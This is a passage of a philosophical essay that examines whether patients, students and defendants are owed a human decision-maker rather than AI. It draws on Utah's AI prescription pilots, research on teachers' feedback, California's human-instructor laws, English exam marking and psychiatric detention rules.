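This shows that Utah doesn't regard the physician's approval as something each patient is owed. Acne patients may still have a claim to a doctor that they have chosen not to press, since they signed up for an AI service and can reach a clinician at any hour.

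An earlier pilot in Utah follows the same pattern. It lets AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterward. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* invoked the principle of "doctor, not device" and said that automation supports human judgment without replacing it. That describes renewals for the first 250 patients fairly well, but not renewals made after the reviews have ended.

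State and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it would not intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wanted the state to halt the Doctronic pilot. The state has instead expanded the experiment, which covered four companies by 9 October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

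It is also unclear who would be liable for a mistake. Normally, the doctor who signs the prescription is liable. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law scholar Michelle Mello says courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Insurance could compensate an injured patient, but it would not give her anyone who could explain why the system renewed a drug she should have stopped taking.

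### Why patients can usually waive the claim

A hospital that treats a patient without her agreement, or leaves her alone with terrible news, wrongs her in particular. Unlike a court, it doesn't condemn her on behalf of the public, so she can usually give up her claim to a doctor without anyone else's permission. A competent adult may also refuse all treatment, even if she will die without it, so it would be odd to forbid her to accept treatment from a machine.

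However, her choice has to be a real one, which means that she knows no doctor will decide and has a decent alternative. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's Office of AI Policy, defends the pilot by pointing to long waits and high prices for ordinary care. These are good reasons to offer people a machine, but they also mean that some will choose it because they can't afford a dermatologist. Taking away the machine would make them worse off, so if they are owed a doctor, the state should make one affordable.

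Some patients can't waive protections on their own. Fadul hopes that Nolla will eventually treat people from the age of 13, and a 13-year-old is probably old enough to have views about acne cream but not to decide alone which protections to give up. A parent could reasonably accept the program for her. But when the decision is whether to turn off an unconscious man's ventilator, he can neither agree nor object, so a person who has considered his case should take responsibility for the decision before anyone acts on it.

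The same is true when a doctor uses power *against* a patient, for example by detaining her in a psychiatric hospital. She didn't ask for this, so she hasn't waived anything. Her position is closer to a defendant's than to that of someone with a cough. To a lesser degree, this is also true of a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

A doctor who is involved only in name satisfies none of these claims. If a physician approved Nolla's prescriptions without looking at them, the patients would get no more explanation or attention than the program gave them, and they might stop asking for a doctor because they thought they already had one. Other agents can often do what is needed. A good program may be able to explain a diagnosis, and a second program may be able to check it. For someone with mild acne, those programs and a clinician on call are probably enough. The woman with lung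 cancer can reasonably ask for a person to be with her when she hears the news, but it needn't be the person who read the scan.

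## Teaching and the student's claim on a teacher

Most adults can decide whether to see a doctor, but the law requires children to go to school. A government that replaced its teachers with machines would be deciding how people who cannot vote spend much of their childhood. It is hard to say in general what it owes them, because teachers do several quite different jobs.

### Four jobs for one teacher

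A teacher explains the material, comments on pupils' work, certifies what they have learned and helps form their characters. A pupil's process-based claim to a human teacher is weakest when she only needs an explanation. Giving her a good geometry book doesn't wrong her, and a program that explains the same geometry and also answers her questions seems no worse in principle. Someone should be accountable for what the school tells her, but that can be the head teacher who chose the program.

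Certifying achievement is more like a welfare decision. A student who fails may lose a university place, so she can reasonably ask for someone who understands the grade and will defend it or change it. As with the childcare refusal, accountability supports a right to call on that person afterwards, but it doesn't require a person to mark every paper. Machines have scored multiple-choice tests for decades, and few students have felt slighted.

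Feedback and character depend more on the relationship between teacher and pupil. The philosopher of education Gert Biesta distinguishes three purposes of education: qualifying people to do things, introducing them to a society's ways of living, and helping them become people who act for themselves, which he calls "subjectification". Biesta worries that schools preoccupied with measurement neglect the third purpose. His warning is useful in applying the equal-results test, since a program that matches a teacher's exam scores may have matched only part of what the teacher achieves. But a pupil's independence is still a result, even if no exam measures it. Biesta could reply that a teacher can't produce an independent person the way one can produce a passing grade, and can only invite a pupil to become one, but it isn't obvious why a program couldn't do that too.

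Nel Noddings, another philosopher of education, offers a reason that is more clearly about process. She describes caring as a relation in which one person attends closely to another and is moved to help with what matters to them, and the other person recognizes this. If a program can't care, a pupil who has only a program is not in such a relation, however well she does. But neither is a pupil whose teacher is indifferent, or whose teacher cares in a way she never notices. A school can require a teacher to be there but can't make her care, just as a hospital could make Smith visit but not for his friend's sake. Noddings wanted schools to keep teachers and pupils together for several years, which would give care a better chance to develop than a rule about who marks the spelling tests.

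### Someone to read the essay

Teachers most often meet this question in practice when they give written feedback. For *‘They want You to Read Their Work’* (2025), Doyle, Nash and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers from nine English schools for about 45 minutes each, and held two online discussions with 9 students aged 13 to 17. The teachers, most of whom had little experience of AI, had first tried or watched a demonstration tool that commented on the spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary of eight- and nine-year-olds. The students only heard a description of it. Four researchers then sorted the responses into themes.

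Teachers hoped the tool would save time and make judgments more consistent. They talked at greater length about the risks, several of which would remain even if the tool were perfectly accurate. One teacher said "these are my students and I should be the one giving them that feedback", and feared losing the chance to tell a student that a piece of writing was interesting. Another, who supplied the study's title, explained that students want to impress their teachers and interest them in who they are. A student said it would be demotivating to know that "no one's ever going to check it".

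Twelve teachers and nine students are too few to show how common these views are, and reactions to a tool that corrects punctuation are a poor guide to what people would think of a good tool. The interviews also took place in early 2024, when AI was much weaker. They are more useful for the reasons people gave. Some of these reasons are plainly about results, since a demotivated student may learn less. The remark about wanting a reader is different, and it can be turned into an argument.

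1. Some of what students write is addressed to someone. A student who argues that her town should close its zoo is trying to convince a reader, as well as practicing paragraphs.
2. A teacher who sets such an essay invites the student to address her.
3. Someone who invites another person to tell her something owes that person her attention.
4. So the teacher owes the student a reading, and she does not give one by passing the essay to a program, even if the program's comments are excellent.

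Suppose two students write equally good essays about the zoo, get identical comments, and improve by the same amount. The first student's teacher read her essay and wrote the comments, while the second student's teacher sent the essay to a program and forwarded its output. If the second student later learns this, she can fairly say that she had been talking to nobody, and this was already true while she was pleased with the comments. Her complaint passes the equal-results test for the same reason as the complaint made by Smith's friend.

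The student's complaint doesn't depend on the difficult question of whether a program can really read. Perhaps it can't, because nothing in an essay could amuse it or change its mind. But she objects because the program is not the reader who invited her to write, and she could make the same complaint if her teacher had secretly paid a graduate to do the marking.

It also has clear limits. A page of spelling corrections is not addressed to anyone, so a program can mark it. A teacher who announces beforehand that a program will write all the comments has not broken any promise to read. Her students would then need to show that the school ought to have given them a reader. They would have some case, because the state makes children write for more than ten years, partly so that they can take part in conversations with other people. It would be strange to make them write so much and have nobody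 read any of it. But that supports a claim to be read fairly often by people who are interested, not to have a teacher read everything.

A teacher can meet the claim without writing all the comments herself. She could read the zoo essay, say what she thought of its argument, and leave the commas to the program. This may not save enough time, though. Two teachers told Doyle and colleagues that they would read the work anyway to check the AI's comments. Teachers in England spend over six hours a week on marking, by one estimate the researchers cite, and another estimate, from 2020, put the saving from AI at about three. A teacher who uses those hours to read properly would give her students more of what, on this argument, they are owed than one who spends them circling errors.

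Students have obligations too. One teacher observed that if students write with AI and teachers mark with AI, the result is an "empty hollow exercise". A student who submits an essay written by a program hasn't addressed her teacher, and can hardly complain that nobody read it. Many students seem to accept this obligation. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928 (Cervantes)* (2026) cites a 2026 California State University survey that drew more than 94,000 responses from students, faculty and staff. Most students said they were uncomfortable submitting AI-generated work as their own. This doesn't show how they feel about AI grading, but it suggests they think it matters who wrote an essay, even when the essay is good.

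### Standing behind what one teaches

In *Why have a human teacher?*, Jarmy (2025) makes a different argument, that "epistemic responsibility" is core to teaching. A human teacher can take responsibility for what she believes and teaches, and can help young people become responsible knowers themselves. Generative AI is designed only to continue a text in a reasonable way, so its design prioritizes plausibility over truth.

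The contrast with plausibility is mostly about results. If a program's history lessons contain no more falsehoods than a teacher's, its design gives pupils no extra reason to complain of being misled. The contrast is also weaker for models trained to give correct answers than it was for earlier models.

The stronger part of the argument is about responsibility. Pupils have to take most of what they learn on trust because they can't check it. When a teacher tells a class that a famine killed a million people, she vouches for the figure. If a pupil finds a source that gives half that number, he can ask her to defend the figure or withdraw it. A program may also correct the figure, but for now it can't be responsible for the error. This supports having a teacher who knows what the program tells her class and is prepared to answer for it. It doesn't show that she must say it herself, since teachers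 already vouch for textbooks they didn't write.

The aim of helping pupils become responsible knowers suggests a further argument, about standards. A teacher who asks her class for evidence shows that she takes the standard seriously by keeping to it herself. She looks things up before asserting them, and she changes her mind when a pupil has the better argument, even though doing so in front of the class may embarrass her. A program can concede a point at once, but it loses nothing by doing so, and pupils may not learn from it what it is like for a person to live by the standard.

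Much of this is again about results, because the hope is that pupils will copy the teacher. Even if pupils taught by a program turned out just as honest and careful about evidence, there would still be a question about who may hold them to these standards. A teacher who copies her lesson notes from a colleague without saying so is badly placed to punish plagiarism, even if the punishment is fair. Similarly, a teacher who has a program write her comments and passes them off as her own has little standing to object when her pupils do the same with their essays.

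A program isn't a hypocrite, but it isn't subject to the standard either, which was Tasioulas's complaint about machine judges and the law. How much this matters depends on the standard. A running coach can legitimately demand times that she could never run herself. Honesty is different because it applies to everyone, including the teacher who demands it. So the argument has some force when a school is forming character, but very little when it is teaching long division. Even in forming character, the argument requires only that children have adults around them who keep to the standards they teach. It does not settle who should explain or mark the work.

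### Large classes and anonymous marks

One objection is that many students never had such a teacher. A student who takes a lecture course with four hundred others may finish it without the lecturer learning her name. One teacher told Doyle and colleagues that she had more than 120 pupils in a single year group and no time to go through every answer on every test. If these students have a claim to a reader, schools and universities have been violating it for a long time.

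Perhaps they have, just as courts that bewilder defendants may be failing in a duty. But that reply is less convincing here, since few people think a good lecture to four hundred students wrongs any of them. It seems more likely that students have a claim to some personal attention during their education, and that a large lecture is acceptable if they get that attention elsewhere. A university that replaced its lectures with a computer program and kept its small seminars might serve its students better than one that did the reverse.

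Anonymous marking is a harder case for anyone who thinks the relationship should be part of all teaching. Examiners often hide students' names so that the relationship can't influence the mark. They have reason to, because research cited by Doyle and colleagues has found that a student's ethnic or socioeconomic background can affect teachers' judgments of the work, as can the teacher's mood. One of the teachers they interviewed said that when you moderate your own class's work, "You want to fight for that child", an impulse that is admirable in a teacher but bad in an examiner.

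This is a good reason to separate feedback from certification. The student is owed a fair final grade, and a stranger or a program may be better able to provide one than someone who likes her. Anonymous marking removes the relationship, but an examiner who doesn't know the student's name can still enjoy her essay, so people who value anonymous marking needn't accept essays that no person reads.

Some of the teachers doubted that a program could judge fairly, because it might miss flair or reject a good answer that the mark scheme didn't foresee. These objections are about results, and better systems may overcome them. But the right result is not always clear. One primary teacher described a meeting where a city's leading teachers went through pupils' texts and could not agree on the level each had reached. She thought an AI system might remove the subjectivity. It would certainly make the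 grades more consistent, but if experienced teachers disagree about what good writing is, somebody has to decide which view the system will apply. A public body could decide that once for everyone, as it could with the severity of criminal sentences.

### Whether the machine teaches better

The most serious objection is that AI feedback may help pupils more. It arrives while the pupil still remembers what she was trying to do. A teacher at a special school said that her pupils never read written comments that come after the lesson, and one of the students pointed out that a teacher with thirty pieces to mark in a couple of days may rush, so AI might be more thorough. If a child could learn to read a year earlier with a program, her teacher's being human would be a poor reason to prefer him.

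The evidence doesn't yet show how often schools face that choice. A 2026 review by Stanford's SCALE Initiative found that only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in school education gave strong causal evidence in any direction, according to the Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148 (Muratsuchi)* (2026). Over half of American students and teachers reported using AI for school in 2025. So schools have adopted AI much faster than researchers have tested it, and the models in published trials are usually older than those in classrooms.

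Existing research doesn't give defenders of teachers much support either. Doyle and colleagues cite several studies in which pupils who get on well with their teachers also achieve more and feel that they belong. But this may be partly because teachers find it easier to get on with pupils who are doing well. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which a chatbot together with a teacher's support met students' need for connection better than the chatbot alone. That result is to be expected, and the experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a teacher alone.

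In most schools the two can be combined. A program can respond to a draft within seconds and a teacher can read the final version, so the pupil gets faster help and still has a reader. The two conflict when a school treats the program as a reason to employ fewer teachers. According to HSJ Chronicle's *Cal State Faculty Seek Protections as Campuses Test AI Tools*, members of the California State University faculty union worry that campuses will encourage instructors to let AI do more of the grading and then enlarge their classes, though no campus had formally done so.

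### California's human teachers

California has written a requirement for human teachers into law four times since 2024. *Assembly Bill No. 2370* (2024), which the governor approved on 2 July, requires the "instructor of record" for a community college course to be a person who meets the usual qualifications. *Senate Bill No. 241* (2025), approved on 1 October, extends the rule to several other jobs, including librarian, counselor and administrator, and adds that staff may still use AI tools.

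AB 2148 covers public schools up to grade 12. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs legislation 6.30.26* (2026) confirms that it became law on 30 June 2026, and EdSource's *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its operative text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), defines a public school employee and a contractor performing services in a public school each to "mean a natural person". No legislator voted against it on the floor of either house. A fourth law, SB 928, applies a similar rule to California State University faculty, and GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026) gives 13 August 2026 as the date of its final enactment.

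The community college and school laws specify who must hold a job but hardly anything about what that person must do. An instructor of record could let a program explain the material, answer the questions and mark the essays, and still be the instructor of record. GovTech's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* notes that AB 2370 does not address using AI for grading or tutoring. An earlier draft, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB2370* (2024), would have forbidden colleges to replace faculty with AI in instructing students and in "regular interaction" with them, so a nominal human would not have been enough. But even this draft allowed AI to support faculty in assessment and tutoring.

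Legislators also removed most of AB 2148's content. The original bill would have let teachers refuse to use educational technology and stopped schools from disciplining them on the basis of AI output. Legislators dropped those parts after objections that schools would be unable to run their attendance and grading systems. The Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) describes what was left as functioning "primarily as a statement of legislative intent". A definition of "employee" probably would not stop a school from buying a tutoring program, since the school hires nobody when it does so. The Assembly committee's analysis of the earlier version described an intention that all of students' interactions with school personnel be with natural persons and not AI, but the law does not include that statement.

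Supporters gave a mixture of reasons, and were open that one was protecting jobs. Sabrina Cervantes, who wrote AB 2370, said that it "seeks to protect all faculty jobs" in the community colleges, especially those of people who represent underserved communities, according to the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *AB 2370 (Cervantes)* (2024). The faculty association that sponsored the bill warned of a threat to fair wages and academic freedom. Al Muratsuchi, who wrote AB 2148, said that teachers should not have to use technology that puts their jobs at risk. These are legitimate interests, but a duty to protect a teacher's job would be owed to the teacher, so breaching it would not give students grounds for complaint.

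Other reasons concern how well students learn. The California Federation of Teachers argued that AI "always will fall far short" of a trained teacher and by definition can never replace the trust between teacher and pupil. The federation values that trust for its results, as "the foundation of lasting educational success", although the argument sounds like a constitutive claim about trust. Its example was two private schools in California where, it said, technology had replaced every teacher, but AB 2148 does not apply to private schools.

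Senator Sabrina Cervantes has given both kinds of reason for SB 928. In *Senate Education Committee Approves Cervantes’ Bill*, from the senator's office, Cervantes says, "We cannot overstate the value of being taught by a person," which could be true even if a program taught just as well. In Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*, the senator says that students need human connection "to learn well", which would be false if a program taught just as well. In *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, also from the senator's office, the president of the California Faculty Association came closer to describing something a student might be owed, speaking of educators who know students, challenge them and invest in their growth. An instructor of record with four hundred students and a grading program would appear to comply with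 the law without doing any of these things.

Committee staff also questioned AB 2370, asking whether the legislature should limit a tool that could help students succeed and whether colleges and unions should instead bargain over the matter locally. Both are fair questions about a law based mainly on results and jobs. They would have less force against a law that specified something every student is owed, but California has not passed one.

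### What a student can give up

When nobody reads a student's essay, the student is the person wronged, so if she is an adult she can usually waive her claim. A nurse who works nights may prefer a cheap course taught entirely by a program, and she doesn't seem to wrong anyone by taking it. A law that requires her college to give her a human instructor goes too far if its only purpose is to honor a claim she doesn't want to press. Certification is an exception because her future patients will rely on the certificate, and she can't waive their interest in its accuracy. A sufficiently reliable program could still protect that interest, with a person available to answer for the result.

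A child can't give up so much. A nine-year-old may well prefer the program to a teacher who sometimes gets cross, and her parents can reasonably agree to let it teach her fractions. But they should not be able to consent for her to an education in which no adult knows her or cares what she thinks. The school has taken charge of her for most of the day, and she can't find such adults for herself.

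A human who is involved in name only would not meet these claims. A teacher who signs comments she has not read gives the student no more attention than the program did, and also deceives the student about it. A substitute teacher, a visiting writer or a classmate who wants to know how the story ends could often meet these claims, and that person need not have the qualifications California requires of an instructor of record. Qualifications matter for explaining chemistry correctly and grading it fairly, which are the parts of teaching where students have the weakest claim to a human.

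## Why the source differs from one domain to another

The strongest claim to a human takes a different form in sentencing, medicine and teaching.

| Domain | Leading source | Who holds the claim | Whether they can waive it | Who could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | The community's authority to condemn, and answerability for the use of force | The defendant, the victim and the public | The defendant can waive only his own part | A public official, or fellow citizens on a jury |
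| Medicine | Respect for the patient's choices and, in continuing care, the relationship | The patient | Usually, if she is a competent adult with a decent alternative | For an explanation, perhaps a program; for company, any caring person; in continuing care, sometimes only her own doctor |
| Teaching | The relationship between a student and someone who attends to her | The student | An adult can; a child can only in part | For an essay, the teacher who asked for it; otherwise any interested adult |

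The childcare applicant would need a separate row in the table. Her claim rests on answerability, she can waive it, and any official with authority over her case could satisfy it.

### Four features of the tasks

A court can imprison a robber without his consent, whereas a clinic mostly treats people who came in asking for help. Someone who offers a service has less to justify than someone who uses force, because the customer can go elsewhere. This is why a defendant's claim to a human decision-maker must be met at sentencing rather than on appeal, while an adult patient can usually waive hers. School combines force and service, since the law makes children attend but a geometry lesson is a service to them.

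The source of authority also differs between medicine and sentencing. A surgeon may operate only because the patient agreed, and a patient who prefers a machine can give its operator the same permission. A judge's authority comes from a public office, so the defendant cannot give it to someone else. Only the public can decide who may sentence him, which is why the table lists officials and jurors rather than anyone he trusts.

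In some tasks, the human's act is part of what the recipient gets. This is true when a student wants a reader, but not when a patient needs a blood count. The argument can become circular, because anyone who wants to keep a human in a task can assert that the human's act is part of the good. One check is to imagine the recipient learning a year later that a machine did the task. The patient probably wouldn't mind, while the student would think she got less than her teacher had led her to expect. The check isn't conclusive, because people can be wrong about what they have lost, but at least it relies on the recipient's view instead of the profession's.

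The length of a relationship affects whether someone has a claim to be dealt with by one particular person. A judge may see a robber for a single morning, and a colleague could take over the case without wronging the robber. But a student who has written for the same teacher since September may reasonably want only that teacher.

These features also affect which legal right would make sense. The African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision in some form. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions entirely. The right to contest is enough for a small refusal that the office can reverse, and the right to opt out suits a service such as diagnosis. Exclusion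 makes most sense for prison sentences, though even there it need only exclude a machine that decides alone.

### Detaining a patient

Involuntary psychiatric detention happens in hospitals, but it looks more like what courts do. In England, doctors recommend it and an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, usually applies for it. The Mental Health Act 1983 requires the doctors to have "personally examined" the patient. The applicant must have "personally seen" the patient within the previous fourteen days, as Local Government Lawyer's *Divisional Court finds Mental Health Act assessments require physical attendance* explains.

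During the coronavirus pandemic, official guidance raised the possibility of assessing patients by video. A health trust in Devon asked the High Court to declare that the Act allowed remote examinations. In 2021 the court refused, holding that both phrases require someone to be physically present with the patient, according to the Law Gazette. The BMJ (2021) reported that the judges wrote that they were "acutely aware" of the difficulties this caused and left any change to Parliament. In 2023 the High Court also ruled out video for the clinician's examination when a detention comes up for renewal, according to the barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers.

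A detained patient's claim differs from the waivable claim of a woman with a cough, though both arise in medicine, so the source doesn't depend on the domain. The hospital is using force on the detained patient without her agreement, so someone must be ready to justify the detention before it begins. But the hospital isn't condemning her as a court would, and no victim is waiting to hear how wrong her conduct was, so the part of a sentencing claim that belongs to victims and the public disappears. Given these features of the detention, we should expect a claim to answerability in advance, held by the patient alone.

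English law demands more than that, since a psychiatrist on a video call is just as human and answerable as one in the room. Much of the added demand is probably about results, because a doctor in the room may notice a tremor that the camera misses. The judges were also interpreting words that Parliament chose in 1983, not deciding what patients are morally owed. But even if video examinations proved equally accurate, some people would still think that a woman about to lose her liberty should be in the same room as the person taking it away. The four features don't explain that conviction, so anyone who holds it needs something closer to Susienka's recognition respect.

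### Expulsion, exams and court-ordered treatment

Expelling a pupil also has more in common with sentencing than with teaching. Suppose a school's software logs every incident and recommends expelling a fourteen-year-old who broke another boy's nose. The school would be condemning what he did as well as removing him. Someone with authority should therefore consider how bad the assault was before the school expels him, and his parents can't waive that requirement on behalf of the other boy. If the school removed him only because his family had moved out of the district, it would not be condemning him, and his position would be close to the childcare applicant's. The teacher who knows him best may be too fond of him, or too tired of him, to decide fairly. But he could reasonably want her to speak for him, and only she can do that as his teacher.

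Certifying exams are a harder case for this explanation because the English rules seem to contradict it. These exams involve no lasting relationship to protect, so the explanation implies that a student has a claim to someone who will defend or correct her mark, but not to a human marker. But Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, forbids AI to act as the sole marker. It defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

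In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) attributes the ban to a requirement for human judgment and to the risks of bias, inaccuracy and poor transparency. Bias and inaccuracy concern results, and the requirement for human judgment is what needs justifying. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for letting AI mark important exams under the right conditions, but thinks current evidence doesn't support a general case for it.

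An article in Tes, an education magazine, suggests justifying human marking by students' legitimate expectations, which "currently" include that a trained examiner will mark their work. A student who began a two-year course on that understanding could fairly complain if the exam board switched to a machine just before the exam, but one who enrolled after the board announced the change could not. The expectation is therefore a reason for boards to give notice, but not to keep human examiners forever.

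The head of Ofqual, Sir Ian Bauckham, gave MPs a reason that fits the four features better. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he said that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. An examiner could still reread scripts on request. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, by the e-Assessment Association, which promotes technology in exams, describes a project in which the AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and sent lower-confidence responses to people. But Williamson points out that agreement with human marks isn't enough to show that an exam measures what it should, and universities and employers also have a stake in whether it does.

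Court-ordered treatment combines several tasks. Suppose a judge sentences a man who stole to pay for heroin, and orders him to attend counseling for a year instead of going to prison. Making the order is part of sentencing. The counseling is a service, although he hasn't chosen it very freely, since he faces prison if he leaves. He might prefer to talk to a computer program at three in the morning, and if a counselor is also available, there is little reason to stop him. But if he misses three sessions, someone must decide whether to report him to the court, which could send him to prison. His counselor may have to make that decision, and she would then owe him a justification for it as well as her attention during sessions.

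The source therefore depends on the task, and the domain is only a rough guide to it. A law requiring humans throughout medicine would cover blood counts as well as psychiatric detention, and could stop a pilot like Utah's without giving anyone a better claim to an answer. Similarly, Taylor's principle of public control seems to apply when a state school expels a pupil, but not when it corrects his spelling.

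### One value or several

All these claims might come from a single value. If respect for persons is fundamental, for example, one could say that a court respects a robber by justifying his punishment and a doctor respects a patient by letting her choose. Alternatively, public authority, consent and friendship might each matter independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) calls the first kind of view monism and the second pluralism. Kant can be read as a monist who derived every moral principle from one. W. D. Ross was a pluralist who thought that we have several basic duties with nothing in common. On an intermediate view, people have to choose among several values, but all of them matter because they contribute to a more fundamental one.

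Susienka comes fairly close to monism, because recognition respect underlies the claim against both judge and doctor. Susienka also suggests that the decisions that most need a human are likely to be those about our liberty, health and relationships, where we are most vulnerable. Vulnerability may explain why sentencing and medicine both raise the question of whether a human must decide, but not why the answers differ. A defendant facing prison and a patient with cancer are both extremely vulnerable, yet the patient can release her doctor from a duty, while the defendant can't release the court from all of its duties.

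A monist can claim to explain more than a pluralist, because just listing authority, consent and friendship doesn't explain what makes them values. The philosopher Patricia Marino replies that an explanation with fewer principles is not better if there really are several values. To win the argument, then, a monist should be able to derive the differences in the table from respect without adding another value. Coercion presents little difficulty, because force overrides a person's choices, so respecting her requires justifying the force.

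Friendship is much harder to explain in terms of respect. Smith respected his friend when he visited her in hospital out of duty, but the visit still disappointed her. A monist could call friendship a special form of respect, but "respect" would then be a name for a group of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about "well-being", which may just be a convenient word for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and so on. A theory on which only well-being matters may therefore not really be monist.

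Pluralists also appeal to regret. Someone who makes the right choice may still reasonably regret what she gave up, which is odd if she chose more of something over less of the same thing. An exam board that hides students' names is right to do so, but each student loses a marker who knows how much she has improved. The philosopher Thomas Hurka answers that monists can regret such losses too. If we give ten units of pleasure to one person when we could have given five to another, we have done better, but we can still be sorry for the second person, who gets nothing. Pluralists reply that this isn't *moral* regret, since for the monist no moral value has been lost. The exam board's regret could be of either kind, so the example does little to decide between the two views.

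A better test is to imagine a machine that is a moral agent. Any moral agent can give recognition respect, so if that were the only source, claims to have a human do the task would disappear from all three domains at once. If there are several sources, the claims would disappear at different times or not at all. The machine could not sentence anyone until a parliament gave it the office, and a teacher who had asked her class for an essay would still owe it to her students to read their work, however responsible the machine was. The second prediction seems more plausible, so there are probably several sources, at least at the level where people make choices. One value might still underlie them, but someone judging a particular claim would have to find out whether it rests on public authority or on a teacher's invitation, because different people can satisfy the two.

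### Walzer's spheres

The political philosopher Michael Walzer offered another way to organize such differences in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that each kind of good a society distributes calls for its own principle. Medical care should go to people who need it, for example, and punishment to people who deserve it. Different goods may also call for different procedures and different people to distribute them, depending on what the goods mean to that society. Walzer considered it unjust for success with one good to let someone take over the others, as when a rich man buys public office.

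The idea extends to machines. A company whose software finds tumors better than any radiologist has earned a place in radiology, but that does not entitle it to decide who goes to prison. Walzer's theory can also handle the mixed cases, because it distinguishes between goods, not between institutions. A lesson and a certificate are different goods even if the same school provides both.

Walzer leaves too much to shared meanings. On his view, claims to have a human do something should vary with what a society thinks it is providing. That is plausible for teaching, since a student would have little reason to expect a reader in a country where everyone thought of school essays as exercises, like scales on a piano. It is much less plausible for detention. If a country came to regard locking up psychiatric patients as routine maintenance, the patients would still have a claim to a justification,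 and would need it more. Shared meanings may therefore explain some of the claims in which a human's act is part of the good, but not the claims that arise from the use of force.

### Whether people are inventing reasons

Each profession has a different reason for keeping its own members. Judges are needed to condemn, doctors to give advice they can stand behind, and teachers to read essays. A sceptic might suspect that people first decide that a human must do the job and then look for a reason that suits it.

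Some psychological evidence supports this suspicion. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, examined attitudes to four uses of AI. For AI art, AI companions and legal AI, most opponents disregarded the potential risks and benefits. A single underlying attitude explained people's views of the different uses better than separate concerns about each one. The researchers conclude that the moral attitude comes first and the reasons later. A summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that someone who offers three objections that each fail under mild scrutiny is probably feeling rather than thinking.

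But an opponent who would still object to AI if it proved beneficial passes the equal-results test, whether she has a sound process-based objection or a prejudice. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that it could be reasonable to oppose AI on principle, whatever its results, then asks whether it is. Marginal Revolution also reports that people who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, even when it would have benefited them. That suggests they were sincere and not just protecting an income, though they could still have been sincerely rationalizing a feeling.

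The single underlying attitude means that someone who objects to AI art is likely to object to legal AI as well, but the two objections may still have different sources. Students who do well in French also tend to do well in history, even though the subjects are different. Most participants in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* did not oppose AI at all, and none of the four uses it covered was medical treatment or teaching.

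Friis and Riley's survey found that people distinguish sharply between jobs. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists school psychologists and fraud examiners among the jobs that AI is capable of doing but that people morally object to giving it. For cashiers, by contrast, people were ready to accept AI before it could do the work. Fraud examiners accuse people rather than look after them, so the resistance may come from the power they have. The jobs that stayed off limits also tended to involve public speaking, which the four features do little to explain.

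The best reply to the sceptic is that the arguments that survive the equal-results test support much less than the professions want. A profession inventing reasons to protect itself would presumably protect all of its work, as California's laws protect teaching jobs while specifying little about what a teacher must do. These arguments offer radiologists and exam markers almost no protection, allow a nurse or a husband to keep a patient company in place of a doctor, and count against a judge who signs whatever a program recommends.

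It also matters whether the people complaining have jobs to protect. The teachers whom Doyle and colleagues interviewed may have been defending their positions, but the student who wanted somebody to check the work had no job at stake. Being a juror isn't a career either, yet for centuries people have wanted ordinary citizens, and not only professional judges, to decide whether a defendant is guilty.

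## Weigh the claim against better or cheaper results

Requiring a human usually means more mistakes, more time or more expense. Whether a sound process-based claim justifies these drawbacks depends partly on how strong the claim is.

### Weights, constraints and absolute bars

Some claims can be outweighed, so an office can set them aside for a large enough benefit of another kind. A patient who wants company when she hears bad news has such a claim. To justify it, she only has to show that the company is worth something to her, and she might sensibly give it up to hear the news two weeks sooner.

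A constraint is stronger, because it forbids an act even when the act would do somewhat more good than harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for his organs, which people universally condemn. Rawling's *Deontology* describes a "threshold constraint" as a prohibition that holds only up to a point. McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontological ethics* (2011) contrasts philosophers who would override a constraint to avoid a catastrophe with traditional Catholic theology, which never permits intentionally killing an innocent person.

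A requirement for a human is a constraint only if leaving the human out wrongs someone in a way that a modest gain can't excuse. Prison sentences are the best candidate. If the state locks a man up and nobody will answer for it, saving money on judges doesn't excuse the wrong to him. But suppose an epidemic has killed most of the judges, and thousands of people will spend years in cells before anyone can hear their cases. If a program could decide those cases reliably, making them wait for a judge would be hard to defend. Nobody can say exactly how large a gain would justify leaving the judge out, just as nobody can say exactly how much danger justifies breaking a promise.

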